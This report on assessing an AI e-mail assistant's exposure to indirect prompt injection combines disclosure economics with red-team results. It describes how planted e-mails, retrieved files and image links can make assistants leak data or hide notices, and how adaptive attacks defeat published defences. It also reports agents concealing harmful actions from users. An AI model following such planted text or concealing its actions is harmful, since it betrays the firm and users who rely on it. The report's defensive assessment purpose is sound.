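A seller can't disclose what it hasn't found out. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their company's future earnings. According to *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023), one of his answers is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager who withholds bad news can look the same as one who has no news.

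Investors then value a silent company at a weighted average:

value after silence = (chance that the manager knows × average value of what such managers hide) + (chance that the manager does not know × average value of all companies)

Both chances are calculated given that the manager has stayed silent. Libgober and colleagues work through a case in which half of all managers know their company's value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Informed managers disclose values above a threshold of just over 40 and hide the rest. Investors value a silent company at the threshold, far above the zero that unravelling would produce. About seven in ten silent managers have nothing to disclose, and the rest are hiding a low value.

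The threshold falls as more managers become informed. If 90% of them knew the value, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 24, and only about a third of the silent managers would be uninformed. Knowledge of prompt injection has also spread. In 2022, when researchers had only just named the attack, a vendor could easily have been unaware that its product was at risk. Four years later that is less plausible, so silence is stronger evidence that the vendor knows of a risk and has not disclosed it.

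Dye's model still leads to too favorable a view of silent AI vendors. It assumes that a manager's knowledge is unrelated to the company's value, so companies with uninformed managers are average ones. But a vendor that has never tested for prompt injection has probably not built its safeguards with the attack in mind, so its ignorance is itself a reason to expect weak containment.

The same uncertainty affects how an assessor should treat reports from third parties. In another example, Libgober and colleagues assume that 60% of managers are informed, that informed managers disclose any value above 40, and that an outside report has a 40% chance of being true and is otherwise random. If the manager stays silent, a report of a value below 40 is about 51% likely to be true under their formula, while a report of a value above 40 is only about 29% likely, because an informed manager would have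 confirmed the good report if it were true. So if the vendor responds to neither, the assessor should trust a researcher's claim that a planted e-mail worked more than a flattering review of the product's security. The difference shrinks in a market where vendors seldom publicise good results either.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the general point that unravelling stops when buyers are unsure both how good the product is and what the seller knows.

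### Disclosure that costs something

Disclosure also costs vendors money, because they need to run tests, have lawyers review the wording and answer the questions that a published weakness provokes. In the example of the five vendors, suppose disclosure costs the equivalent of 25 points. The vendor at 90 still gains by disclosing, and so does the vendor at 70, which keeps 45 points after the cost but would get only 40 by staying silent. The vendor at 50 would keep only 25 by disclosing, so it does better to stay silent along with the two below it, because buyers value a silent vendor at 30, the average of the three. A silent vendor's product may therefore be much better than the worst, as the one at 50 is.

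Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, separately study managers who face a cost of disclosure and managers who may lack information. In both cases, managers disclose only sufficiently good news. The firm's assessor usually can't tell which reason kept a vendor silent, but the reason affects the next step. A vendor that was avoiding the cost of publication may answer a private question, while one that has never run a test has no results to share.

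Limited space has a similar effect. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts that a salesman could report. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, so the buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the weakest one reported, which is much milder than assuming the worst. This reasoning suits a trust page with a few headline items, though the model requires comparing facts on one scale, which is hard to do for encryption and resistance to planted text. Limited space doesn't excuse a vendor's silence when a buyer has asked directly.

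Grossman also argues that when a product's quality is too costly to describe or verify, a warranty against a visible failure can replace disclosure, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. For the assistant, the equivalent would be a promise to compensate the firm for any message that an attacker caused. But Grossman's result assumes that the chance of a failure depends only on the seller's quality, and here it also depends on how often attackers try and which settings the customer changes. Even a vendor with strong containment might therefore refuse to make the promise, so a refusal is weak evidence of poor safeguards. An offer would be much stronger evidence of good safeguards, because the promise would be expensive for a vendor with poor ones.

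### Buyers who do not draw the inference

Unravelling also depends on buyers punishing silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they believed, so they could check whether senders withheld information by mistake or because they expected receivers not to punish them for it.

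Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the game did not lead to full disclosure. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told.

Buyers of AI products rarely get that kind of feedback. A firm that chooses a silent vendor may never learn whether a planted e-mail would have worked, and it may not trace the cause even after a leak. The experiment was a simple game, so it can't show how many real software buyers make the mistake. But it makes it plausible that vendors stay silent because they correctly expect few customers to object.

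If buyers in the example of the five vendors kept assuming that a silent vendor's product stops 50 planted e-mails in 100, the vendors whose products stop 10 and 30 would profit from staying silent, and the vendor whose product stops 50 would have no reason to disclose. The silent products would stop 30 on average, while buyers would pay for 50. A careful assessor should assume 30, but would be wrong to assume 10.

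When one buyer reads too little into a vendor's silence, other buyers are affected too. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of how companies decide whether to publish earnings forecasts, models a market in which share prices don't fully reflect the bad news that silence implies. Companies are then under less pressure to disclose, so they disclose less. If the same happens in the AI market, a careful assessor will find fewer useful documents because other buyers never asked for them.

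### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far silence should change an assessor's estimate. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 30 of every 100 vendors of e-mail assistants have strong containment and 70 have weak containment. If 40% of the strong vendors and 80% of the weak ones are silent about prompt injection, the chance that a silent vendor is strong is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 18%.

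The table compares this with a market in which 80% of strong vendors and 90% of weak ones are silent.

| | 40% and 80% silent | 80% and 90% silent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vendors that are silent | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Weak vendors that are silent | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Chance that a silent vendor is strong | 12 of 68, about 18% | 24 of 87, about 28% |
| Chance that a vendor that discloses is strong | 18 of 32, about 56% | 6 of 13, about 46% |

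In the market on the right, strong and weak vendors behave nearly alike, so silence lowers the estimate only from 30% to 28%, which is too little to affect a purchase. A disclosure is more informative than silence there, because it is rare and a strong vendor is twice as likely to make one.

The overall rate of silence limits how much a buyer can infer from one vendor's silence, even if the buyer doesn't know how often strong and weak vendors each stay silent. If 95 of the 100 vendors are silent, at most five of the 30 strong ones can have disclosed anything. At least 25 of the 95 silent vendors must then be strong, so silence can't lower the estimated chance that a vendor is strong from 30% to below 26%. In the AI Agent Index, 23 of 30 agents had no documented defences against prompt injection. At that rate the lower limit would be about 9%, so silence could still be quite informative, but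 only if nearly all the vendors that disclosed were strong, which a buyer can't tell from the Index.

An assessor can judge which column fits better from what else the vendor has documented. If a vendor has a long page on the risks of its AI that covers invented facts, bias and copyright but leaves out prompt injection, the left-hand column fits better, because the vendor clearly documents risks and the omission needs an explanation. A vendor with three short help pages probably omits most things, so the right-hand column fits better. The firm's vendor has written about encryption and data retention but apparently not about risks specific to AI, so it is closer to the right-hand column.

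A legal duty to warn would also change the shares. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on user information apply, a vendor that leaves prompt injection out of a covered product's documentation either considers the risk insignificant or is breaking the rules, though most buyers can't draw that conclusion yet.

Silence in reply to a direct question is far stronger evidence than silence in a manual, because answering one customer takes little effort and a vendor that has been asked can't have overlooked the subject. Suppose that, of the silent vendors in the right-hand column, 10% of the 24 strong ones and 60% of the 63 weak ones would refuse to answer. About 6% of those that refused would have strong containment. These percentages are also invented, but they show why an assessor who has found nothing in the documents should spend the next hour asking questions rather than refining the estimate.

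### Candid vendors and small vendors

Buyers who study disclosures closely can end up punishing the vendors that make them. Suppose one vendor publishes that 11 of 500 planted e-mails succeeded, and a competitor whose assistant has the same permissions publishes nothing. If the assessor records a known weakness for the first vendor and nothing for the competitor, the competitor may win the contract, which would teach both vendors to publish less. This is a realistic worry because senders in Jin and colleagues' game withheld information according to how they expected receivers to react.

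With no other evidence, the worry is a reason not to rate the silent vendor's product above a candid competitor's product with a similar design and permissions. Marking a vendor down merely for admitting the limitation would also be a mistake in the worked example, where disclosure raises the chance of strong containment from 30% to about 50%. That result assumes that vendors with strong containment disclose more often. The assumption could fail if, for instance, lawyers at the weakest vendors insisted on a warning to reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

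If 150 of 500 attempts had succeeded, though, the firm should count that against the product, however honest the vendor was. One firm of 400 people won't change what vendors publish by following this rule. But if many buyers followed it, vendors would gain nothing by staying silent, and some of the pressure to disclose that Grossman describes would return.

Small vendors might object that it is unfair to assume the worst of them. An outside test costs them about as much as it costs a large vendor, but they have fewer customers to pay for it. They are also less likely to have a security team that has examined the attack. Both points make silence weaker evidence of bad containment, so an assessor who wrote "the vendor is hiding a weakness" would be going beyond the evidence.

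But these excuses don't make the product any safer. In the more lenient version of the example, a silent vendor still has a 72% chance of weak containment, and the firm bears the loss if a stranger's e-mail causes the product to send out the firm's files. The assessor can plan for an uncontained attack without accusing the vendor of anything, and can accept evidence that is easier to provide than a published report. Even a small vendor could easily offer a half-hour call with an engineer and a trial account.

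## Deciding whether the attack applies and questioning the vendor

An assessor can decide whether prompt injection applies to a product without the vendor's cooperation, because the answer depends on what the product reads and what it can do. The assessor lists the known attacks, traces the product's data flows, records how well established the threat is, and only then questions the vendor, whose answers are easier to judge once the assessor knows what an attacker could do with the product.

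### Listing attacks from public catalogues

An assessor who starts from the vendor's security page will check encryption, retention and access control but overlook the attack, as the page does. An assessor can also overlook it out of habit. In *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn that assessors who take their criteria from traditional IT systems may miss important threats specific to AI.

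The shortest public catalogue is OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection leads the 2026 edition, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (more power to act than is safe). The other seven entries include poisoned training data, misinformation and runaway use of computing resources.

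OWASP's ranking combines a vote of practitioners, which counts for 75%, with data on 6,639 real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection came first although the databases contain few incidents of it. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which organisations work so hard to block the attack that few successes become public. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers rarely try the attack or victims rarely notice it. The assessor needs the list only to establish that the attack belongs in the assessment. The attack's rank is a judgement about the whole market and doesn't give the likelihood for one product.

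The project's leaders limit this list to models used as a component of an application. For models that have tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems, they refer readers to OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The firm's assistant can send e-mail, so its assessor needs both lists, even if the vendor calls the product a writing aid rather than an agent.

OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the opening page of its AI Exchange guide, is more useful for the next step because it gives the conditions under which each attack applies. Indirect prompt injection applies when the system inserts untrusted data into a prompt. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, ATLAS, draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers, so it also helps show how well established a threat is.

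The catalogues will add more than one row to the register. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, discusses two attacks besides prompt injection. One is memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually corrupts what an agent remembers. The other is the compromise of a tool the agent uses. Each attack needs its own assessment, because a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

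### Tracing what the product reads and what it can do

OWASP recommends drawing the flow of data, instructions and actions through a system and naming an owner or supplier for each part. For prompt injection, the drawing should answer three questions:

- What text from outsiders reaches the model?
- What private data can the model read?
- What can the product send or change?

The assessor can find many of the answers in a trial account. For instance, when an administrator connects the assistant to a mailbox, the permission screen usually shows whether the assistant can send messages or only read them.

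**Text from outsiders.** Outsiders' text can reach the model through incoming e-mail and through the firm's shared files, which the assistant searches for relevant passages to add to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). The employee sees only the question they typed, not the added passages. A proposal that a supplier saved to a shared folder last year could therefore bring a planted instruction into a conversation about something else. Images and audio count too, since OWASP's 2026 definition of prompt injection includes instructions hidden in them.

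**Private data.** The assessor should record what the assistant can read, which may be more than the employee can. OWASP warns that the databases such assistants search rarely enforce the permissions of the original files. An attacker who misdirects one employee's assistant might therefore reach a salary file that the employee can't open. Deleting a file may also leave its text in the database.

An assistant that can't send e-mail may still be able to send data to an attacker. OWASP describes a case in which a manipulated model includes an image from the attacker's server in its answer and puts private data in the image's web address. When the employee's device loads the image, it sends the data to that server. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the assistant displays links and images, as well as whether it sends e-mail.

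### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the ability to communicate externally. The firm's assistant has all three. The Frontier Model Forum uses an e-mail agent as its example and suggests a way to limit each property.

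| Property | Why the firm's assistant has it | How to limit it | What the firm would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Anyone can e-mail an employee | Process mail only from trusted senders | Help with messages from new customers |
| Private data | It reads inboxes and shared files | Restrict which messages and files it can read | Answers that draw on older correspondence |
| External communication | It can send e-mail | Allow outgoing mail only to approved recipients | Automatic replies to anyone else |

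Meta turned the same idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property covers changing things as well as communicating, so an assistant that can delete files but not send them would have it. An assistant that sends replies automatically also breaks this rule.

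Both tests take a few minutes and need no information that only the vendor has. But a product that passes is not necessarily safe:

- The trifecta concerns only the theft of data. An assistant that only summarises e-mail may have no way to send anything out, yet a planted instruction could still change a supplier's bank details in the summary.
- An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still do damage. If it reads strangers' messages and can place orders, a stranger might make it place one, even though it has no access to private data.
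- "Trusted" senders can pass on an attack. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox, the planted e-mail comes from an approved address.
- Memory can defeat a rule that applies to each session. An assistant might store a planted instruction in a session in which it can't send anything and follow it in a later one in which it can.

Human approval, the usual safeguard when an agent has all three properties, also has limits. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may ignore approval requests or click through them, which creates an illusion of oversight. An employee who approves 60 routine replies a day is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

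If a system fails the tests, its design makes theft possible. The result doesn't show how often an attack would work, because the model may resist many planted instructions and the vendor may have added filters.

### Recording how well established the threat is

The register should also show how good the evidence for the threat is. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), better known as SP 800-30, provides a scale for this, with levels based on who has seen or described the threat.

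| Relevance | NIST's criterion, in brief | Example for the firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The organisation has seen it | The firm's logs show that a planted e-mail misdirected an assistant |
| Expected | The organisation's peers or partners have seen it | A client reports such an attack on its own assistant |
| Anticipated | A trusted source has reported it | Researchers and Microsoft document EchoLeak |
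| Predicted | A trusted source has predicted it | A government agency warns that such attacks are likely |
| Possible | A somewhat credible source has described it | An unknown blogger describes the attack without evidence |
| Not applicable | The threat depends on technology or conditions that are absent | The product gives no outsiders' text to a model |

The right entry for the firm's assistant is "anticipated". EchoLeak showed that an outsider's e-mail could make an office assistant leak internal data, and the firm's product has the same three properties that made the attack possible in Copilot. The vendor's silence doesn't change the entry, because the vendor's acknowledgement isn't one of the criteria.

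The rating has to refer to a specific event. Trusted sources have reported that a planted e-mail can extract data from an assistant, but the small number of recorded incidents gives little support for the claim that criminals are using the method against firms of 400 people. An assessor who wanted a separate row for criminal use against such firms might rate it only "predicted".

If a firm tries a planted e-mail in its own trial account and the attack succeeds, it is clearer to keep the entry as "anticipated" and record the trial beside it than to change the entry to "confirmed". The trial shows that the product is susceptible, but no attacker was involved.

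NIST's scale grades the evidence for a threat, not its probability, so the assessor has to estimate likelihood separately. A firm could confirm an attack that happens once in ten years yet have heard only rumours of one that happens every week.

### A product that the attack barely reaches

Suppose the firm is also considering a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the staff handbook. The chatbot uses a language model, so prompt injection belongs on the list of attacks to check, but the rest of the procedure gives a very different result.

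| | E-mail assistant | Handbook chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Any e-mail, and files from outside the firm | None. Two people in human resources write the handbook |
| Private data | Inboxes and shared files | None beyond the handbook, which all staff may read |
| Sending or changing | Sends e-mail | Nothing. It displays plain text without links or images |
| Relevance of indirect prompt injection | Anticipated | Not applicable |

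An entry of "Not applicable" needs a reason that somebody else can check. For example, "Not applicable because only two employees can edit the handbook, the chatbot reads no other source, and its answers contain no links or images. We checked this in the trial account in October 2026 and will review it if anyone connects another source." An entry that says only that the vendor reports no such issue is inadequate because it relies on the vendor's silence.

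Employees can still type instructions into the chatbot, so direct prompt injection remains possible. But an employee who gets it to give a silly answer misleads only themselves, and employees are allowed to read everything in the handbook. The assessor can record the direct attack as applicable but low-impact.

It is easy to confuse an attack that can't reach the model with one that reaches it but can't cause a particular harm. OWASP gives the example of a system that is open to indirect injection but has no way to send data to an attacker. If the company's only concern is a leak, OWASP considers the threat theoretical and sees no need to treat the risk. That conclusion doesn't hold for a company that also relies on the system's summaries to pay invoices, because the attack applies to that use.

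A change of technology can also replace one attack with another. A conventional spam filter sorts messages without following instructions, so prompt injection doesn't apply to it. But spammers can choose words that make the filter misclassify a message, an attack that OWASP lists separately as evasion.

### Ten questions for the vendor

A vendor asked "Do you protect against prompt injection?" can simply answer "yes". The vendor may also know the attack by another name, so the assessor should describe it as a case where someone outside the firm puts text in an e-mail or file and the assistant follows it as an instruction. The questions below draw on OWASP's conditions for each threat and on the Frontier Model Forum's layers of an agent, which are the model, the software around it and its tools.

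1. Which content from outside our firm reaches the model, including hidden text, attachments, images and search results?
2. Can the assistant read only what the employee using it may open, and does it lose access when we delete a file or change its permissions?
3. Which actions can it take without an employee's approval, and who can turn the approval step off?
4. To which addresses and services can it send data, and does it display links or images that the model has written?
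5. What does it remember between tasks, and can our administrator inspect and delete it?
6. Which safeguards does ordinary software enforce, and which depend on a model recognising an attack?
7. When did you last test this product against planted instructions, on which version, by what method, and what share of attempts succeeded?
8. Which company's model do you use, and will you tell us when you change the model, its instructions or its tools?
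9. Could we tell from the logs which e-mail or file led to a particular action?
10. Which safeguards do you expect us to provide?

Question 6 matters because the two kinds of safeguard fail differently. If ordinary software blocks outside recipients, the wording of an e-mail can't change the rule. A filter that uses a model to recognise attacks will miss some, so the assessor needs to know how often it fails. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using both and advises against relying on detection alone.

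Many buyers already send vendors a standard questionnaire, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ for cloud services or HECVAT, which universities use. They can attach these ten questions and drop any that their edition already covers. General questions about data handling don't replace them. For example, OWASP suggests asking the host of an external model where the model runs, how long the host keeps data, what it logs and whether it trains on customers' input. Those are sensible questions about confidentiality, but a vendor could answer them all well even if its assistant follows instructions in e-mails from strangers.

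### Grading the replies

The assessor should grade each answer separately, since a vendor may have good test results and poor logs.

| Reply | Example | What it is worth | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report with method and date | "In August, outside testers sent 500 planted e-mails to version 4.2. Here is their report." | Direct evidence about the product as tested | Compare the tested settings with the firm's |
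| Description of safeguards | "Administrators can block outside recipients." | A claim the firm can check, but no success rate | Try the safeguard in a trial account |
| Pointer to the model maker | "Our model provider handles that." | At best, evidence about the model alone | Ask what the vendor tested after adding its own tools |
| General assurance | "We follow industry best practice." | Almost nothing | Repeat the specific question |
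| No reply | Two requests go unanswered | Some evidence of weak safeguards | Count only the safeguards the firm can verify itself |

The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the product. A careful report showing that most attacks succeeded would get the highest grade, even though its findings might be the reason not to buy the product.

OWASP points out that a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the sources it searches can invalidate earlier test results, so the assessor should ask for new ones after a major update. If no results exist, somebody has to run the tests. OWASP advises buyers to have direct injection tested based on what counts as harm in their own use, and the same advice makes sense for planted e-mails.

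Suppose the firm's vendor replies that its model provider has strong defences against prompt injection and that an auditor has approved its security. This reply refers the firm to the model maker and offers a general assurance, so the firm still knows nothing about the assistant. The assessor repeats question 4, and an engineer replies that an administrator can limit outgoing mail to the firm's own addresses, although the setting is off by default. This answer describes a safeguard that the firm can check.

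The assessor turns on the setting in the trial account and asks the assistant to send a harmless file to a private address, and the message doesn't go out. If ordinary software enforces the rule, the test needs no attack text, because the software would treat a planted instruction the same way as an employee's request. But the result would look much the same on screen if the model had merely followed an instruction not to write to outsiders, which a planted e-mail might override. The assessor therefore also needs the engineer to confirm whether software or the model enforces the rule.

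If it does operate outside the model, the firm has good evidence that the assistant can't e-mail a file to a stranger while the setting is on. The trial doesn't rule out a false summary or a leak through a link or image. The notes should show that question 7 remains unanswered.

### Why a SOC 2 report does not settle the matter

Vendors often answer security questions by sending a SOC 2 report, which many people call a certificate. The report gives an independent accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria always include security and can also include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a specific date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over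 a period, often six to twelve months.

The vendor decides which controls to describe within those general criteria, and the criteria don't require a test with planted e-mails. An auditor might confirm that only authorised staff can enter the vendor's systems, that engineers review software changes, and that the vendor responds to incidents. The assistant could still follow a stranger's instruction, because it uses access that the firm has deliberately given it.

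The report is still worth reading because its system description shows whether the audit covered the AI assistant or only an older product. The description may exclude the model maker's services, in which case the auditor did not examine them. It also lists the controls that the vendor assumes its customers have in place, which may partly answer question 10. A vendor could ask the auditor to test safeguards against prompt injection, so the assessor should search the report for them before dismissing it.

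### How responsibility divides

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a shared responsibility. It expects model developers to work on defences against prompt injection and to help the companies that build on their models. Companies that deploy agents should limit the agents' access, run them in closed environments, monitor them and, where appropriate, keep logs. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant, and the possible damage grows with those permissions.

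The firm's case doesn't fit these roles neatly. Its vendor built the assistant but not the model, and the firm is a user that also sets permissions for 400 people. The Forum also has an interest in the division, since its members sell models and benefit if others share the blame for failures. OWASP offers a more practical method, which is to assign responsibility for each component instead of giving each company a single role. For the e-mail assistant, the result might look like this:

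| Task | Model maker | Product vendor | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model resist planted instructions | Trains and tests the model | Chooses the model and tests it inside the assistant | Asks for both sets of results |
| Limit what the assistant can read and send | No direct role | Builds limits that the model can't override | Sets the limits and reviews them |
| Require approval for risky actions | No direct role | Builds the approval step | Decides which actions need it and gives staff time to check |
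| Record what the assistant did | Logs use of the model, if it hosts it | Provides logs that link actions to their sources | Reads them and investigates |
| Manage changes | Tells vendors about new versions | Retests and tells customers | Repeats the assessment |

The table shows what the vendor's answers should cover. If the vendor says only that the model maker is responsible for prompt injection, it has answered part of the first row and none of the others. The table also shows where no one is responsible for a task. For example, an approval step helps little if the vendor assumes that employees read every message while the firm assumes that the assistant has already checked them.

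If a supplier fails at a task the firm gave it, the firm still bears the consequences. OWASP advises an organisation that can't implement a safeguard itself to require the supplier to provide it and to check the evidence. For the firm, that could mean a contract clause requiring the vendor to give notice before changing the model or adding a new way to send data.

Some vendors will still not answer. OWASP gives the customer three options when a supplier's safeguards remain unclear after a request: accept the risk, add its own safeguards, or not use the supplier. Here the firm could limit outgoing mail to its own addresses even if it learns nothing more about the vendor's filters. If its managers accept the risk instead, the assessor should give them the unanswered questions along with the rating, so they know which parts of the rating rest on assumptions.

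## Estimating how often an attack would succeed

The firm's assessor knows that a stranger's e-mail can reach the assistant's model, but not how often the assistant would follow an instruction planted in one. Testers measure this with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. If they send 200 e-mails telling the assistant to send out a file, and it does so for six of them, the rate is 3%. The assessor has to estimate separately how often attacks would happen and how much harm a successful one would do.

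### What counts as an attempt and as a success

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents were reading, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models.

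Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts. Yet participants found at least one working attack against it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The rate per attempt is useful for a firm that expects an occasional planted e-mail, but the share of scenarios is more relevant if an attacker will keep trying until something works.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, at 8.5%, but the model carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In nearly half of those cases, its answer failed the organisers' other criteria, such as concealment. If the firm's assistant sends a contract to a stranger, the contract has leaked whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the 16% figure would be the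 relevant one.

A product can also score well on attack tests because it completes few tasks of any kind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an attack success rate of only 1.2% for Nemotron 3 Ultra in one test, but notes that the model completed few tasks even when nobody attacked it. An assistant that often fails to send e-mail for its own user will often fail to send it for an attacker too. Testers should therefore record how many ordinary tasks the product completes.

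### What changes the rate

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the model. Reflection AI ran 11 models in the same agent software and planted the same fixed message in the material they were reading. Over 949 attempts per model, the success rate ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. A vendor that won't name its model is therefore withholding important information.

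An attack's success rate can depend on the product around the model. When Reflection AI added a short instruction to ignore commands found in such material, Inkling 1T's rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards.

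**The attacker's goal.** In Gray Swan's competition, attacks succeeded an average of 2.5% of the time against coding agents and 4.8% against agents that used tools such as e-mail or shop systems. One scenario closely resembles the firm's case. An agent looking for urgent e-mails reads a fake marketing message that causes it to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave the notice out of its summary. A rule against sending e-mails to outside recipients would not prevent this.

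A goal is also harder to achieve when the attacker knows less. Participants in the competition could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a harder task, in which the attacker must extract private information without knowing what the conversation contains.

**The attacker's skill and persistence.** OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios and ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

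For e-mail, SecurityWeek reports Google DeepMind's results for an automated attack that discards failed messages and develops promising ones. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The second figure is more than six times Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition, a rate that averages attempts by beginners and experts.

### Published defences that failed against adaptive attacks

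An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks against 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

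Two of the defences change the prompt, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also got past three of four detection filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, human testers collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

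These results don't mean that 90% of planted e-mails would work against the firm's assistant. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and their software attacked the filters using each filter's confidence score, which a stranger e-mailing the firm can't see. They also tested each defence in isolation, using models and defences from 2025 or earlier. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

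But a stranger can practise the attack first if anyone can open a trial account with the firm's vendor. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine, and the resulting attack then worked on the real agent, changing prices and cancelling another customer's order.

Adaptive attacks may therefore succeed often even when known attacks rarely do. Reflection AI added an instruction that reduced the attack success rate against its own model, Beam, from 3.1% to 0.3%, but Nasr and colleagues defeated defences of this kind by changing the attack. Reflection AI claims the reduction only for one fixed attack in its own software.

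### The newest figures from model developers

| Model | Test | How the developer counts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Each query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | One attempt | See Anthropic's card | 0.2% |
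| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | See Anthropic's card | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Each attempt | Off, then on | 31.5%, then 0.5% |
| Beam | One fixed message, 949 attempts | Each attempt | Added instruction off, then on | 3.1%, then 0.3% |

The Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the second as a resistance rate of 99.79%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 figures without the safeguard setting, so an assessor should look up the setting in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The Opus 4.8 figures are in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

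The rates in the table, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra, don't reliably show that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant, even though both come from Gray Swan tests with 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, appears in both developers' comparisons, with a rate of 20.0% in the passage from Anthropic and 27.0% in OpenAI's card. The selection of attacks, the version of the model or the safeguards may have differed. A discrepancy of this size probably can't account for the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and Sol in Anthropic's comparison, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

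The choice of test can reverse the models' ranking. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's indirect tests, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6 did better than Sol, with rates of 2.94% for Luna and 3.32% for Terra against Sol's 3.77%. They did worse than Sol in the Gray Swan comparison that Anthropic published.

Developers may also test a model with the same kind of attack they used to train it. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then reports how well they resist automated attacks from the same programme. Astra's low attack success rate in that test is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the model would resist other methods. A test can also favour other developers' models if its attacks were developed against one developer's. Reflection AI warns that Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned its attacks against Claude models, so it may be less effective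 against others.

An assessor can still use the cards to compare successive models from one developer on the same test, or the same model with and without safeguards. If the vendor built its assistant on Opus 4.8, for example, the assessor should start from 31.5% unless the vendor shows that its safeguards are equivalent to Anthropic's. Either way, the figure would come from tests of Anthropic's browser agent, not the vendor's e-mail assistant.

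### How far the competition results carry over

Gray Swan's competition is better for comparing developers because participants attacked all 13 models under the same rules, without knowing which model was which. However, developers sponsored the competition and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, so it was not fully independent. The models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them.

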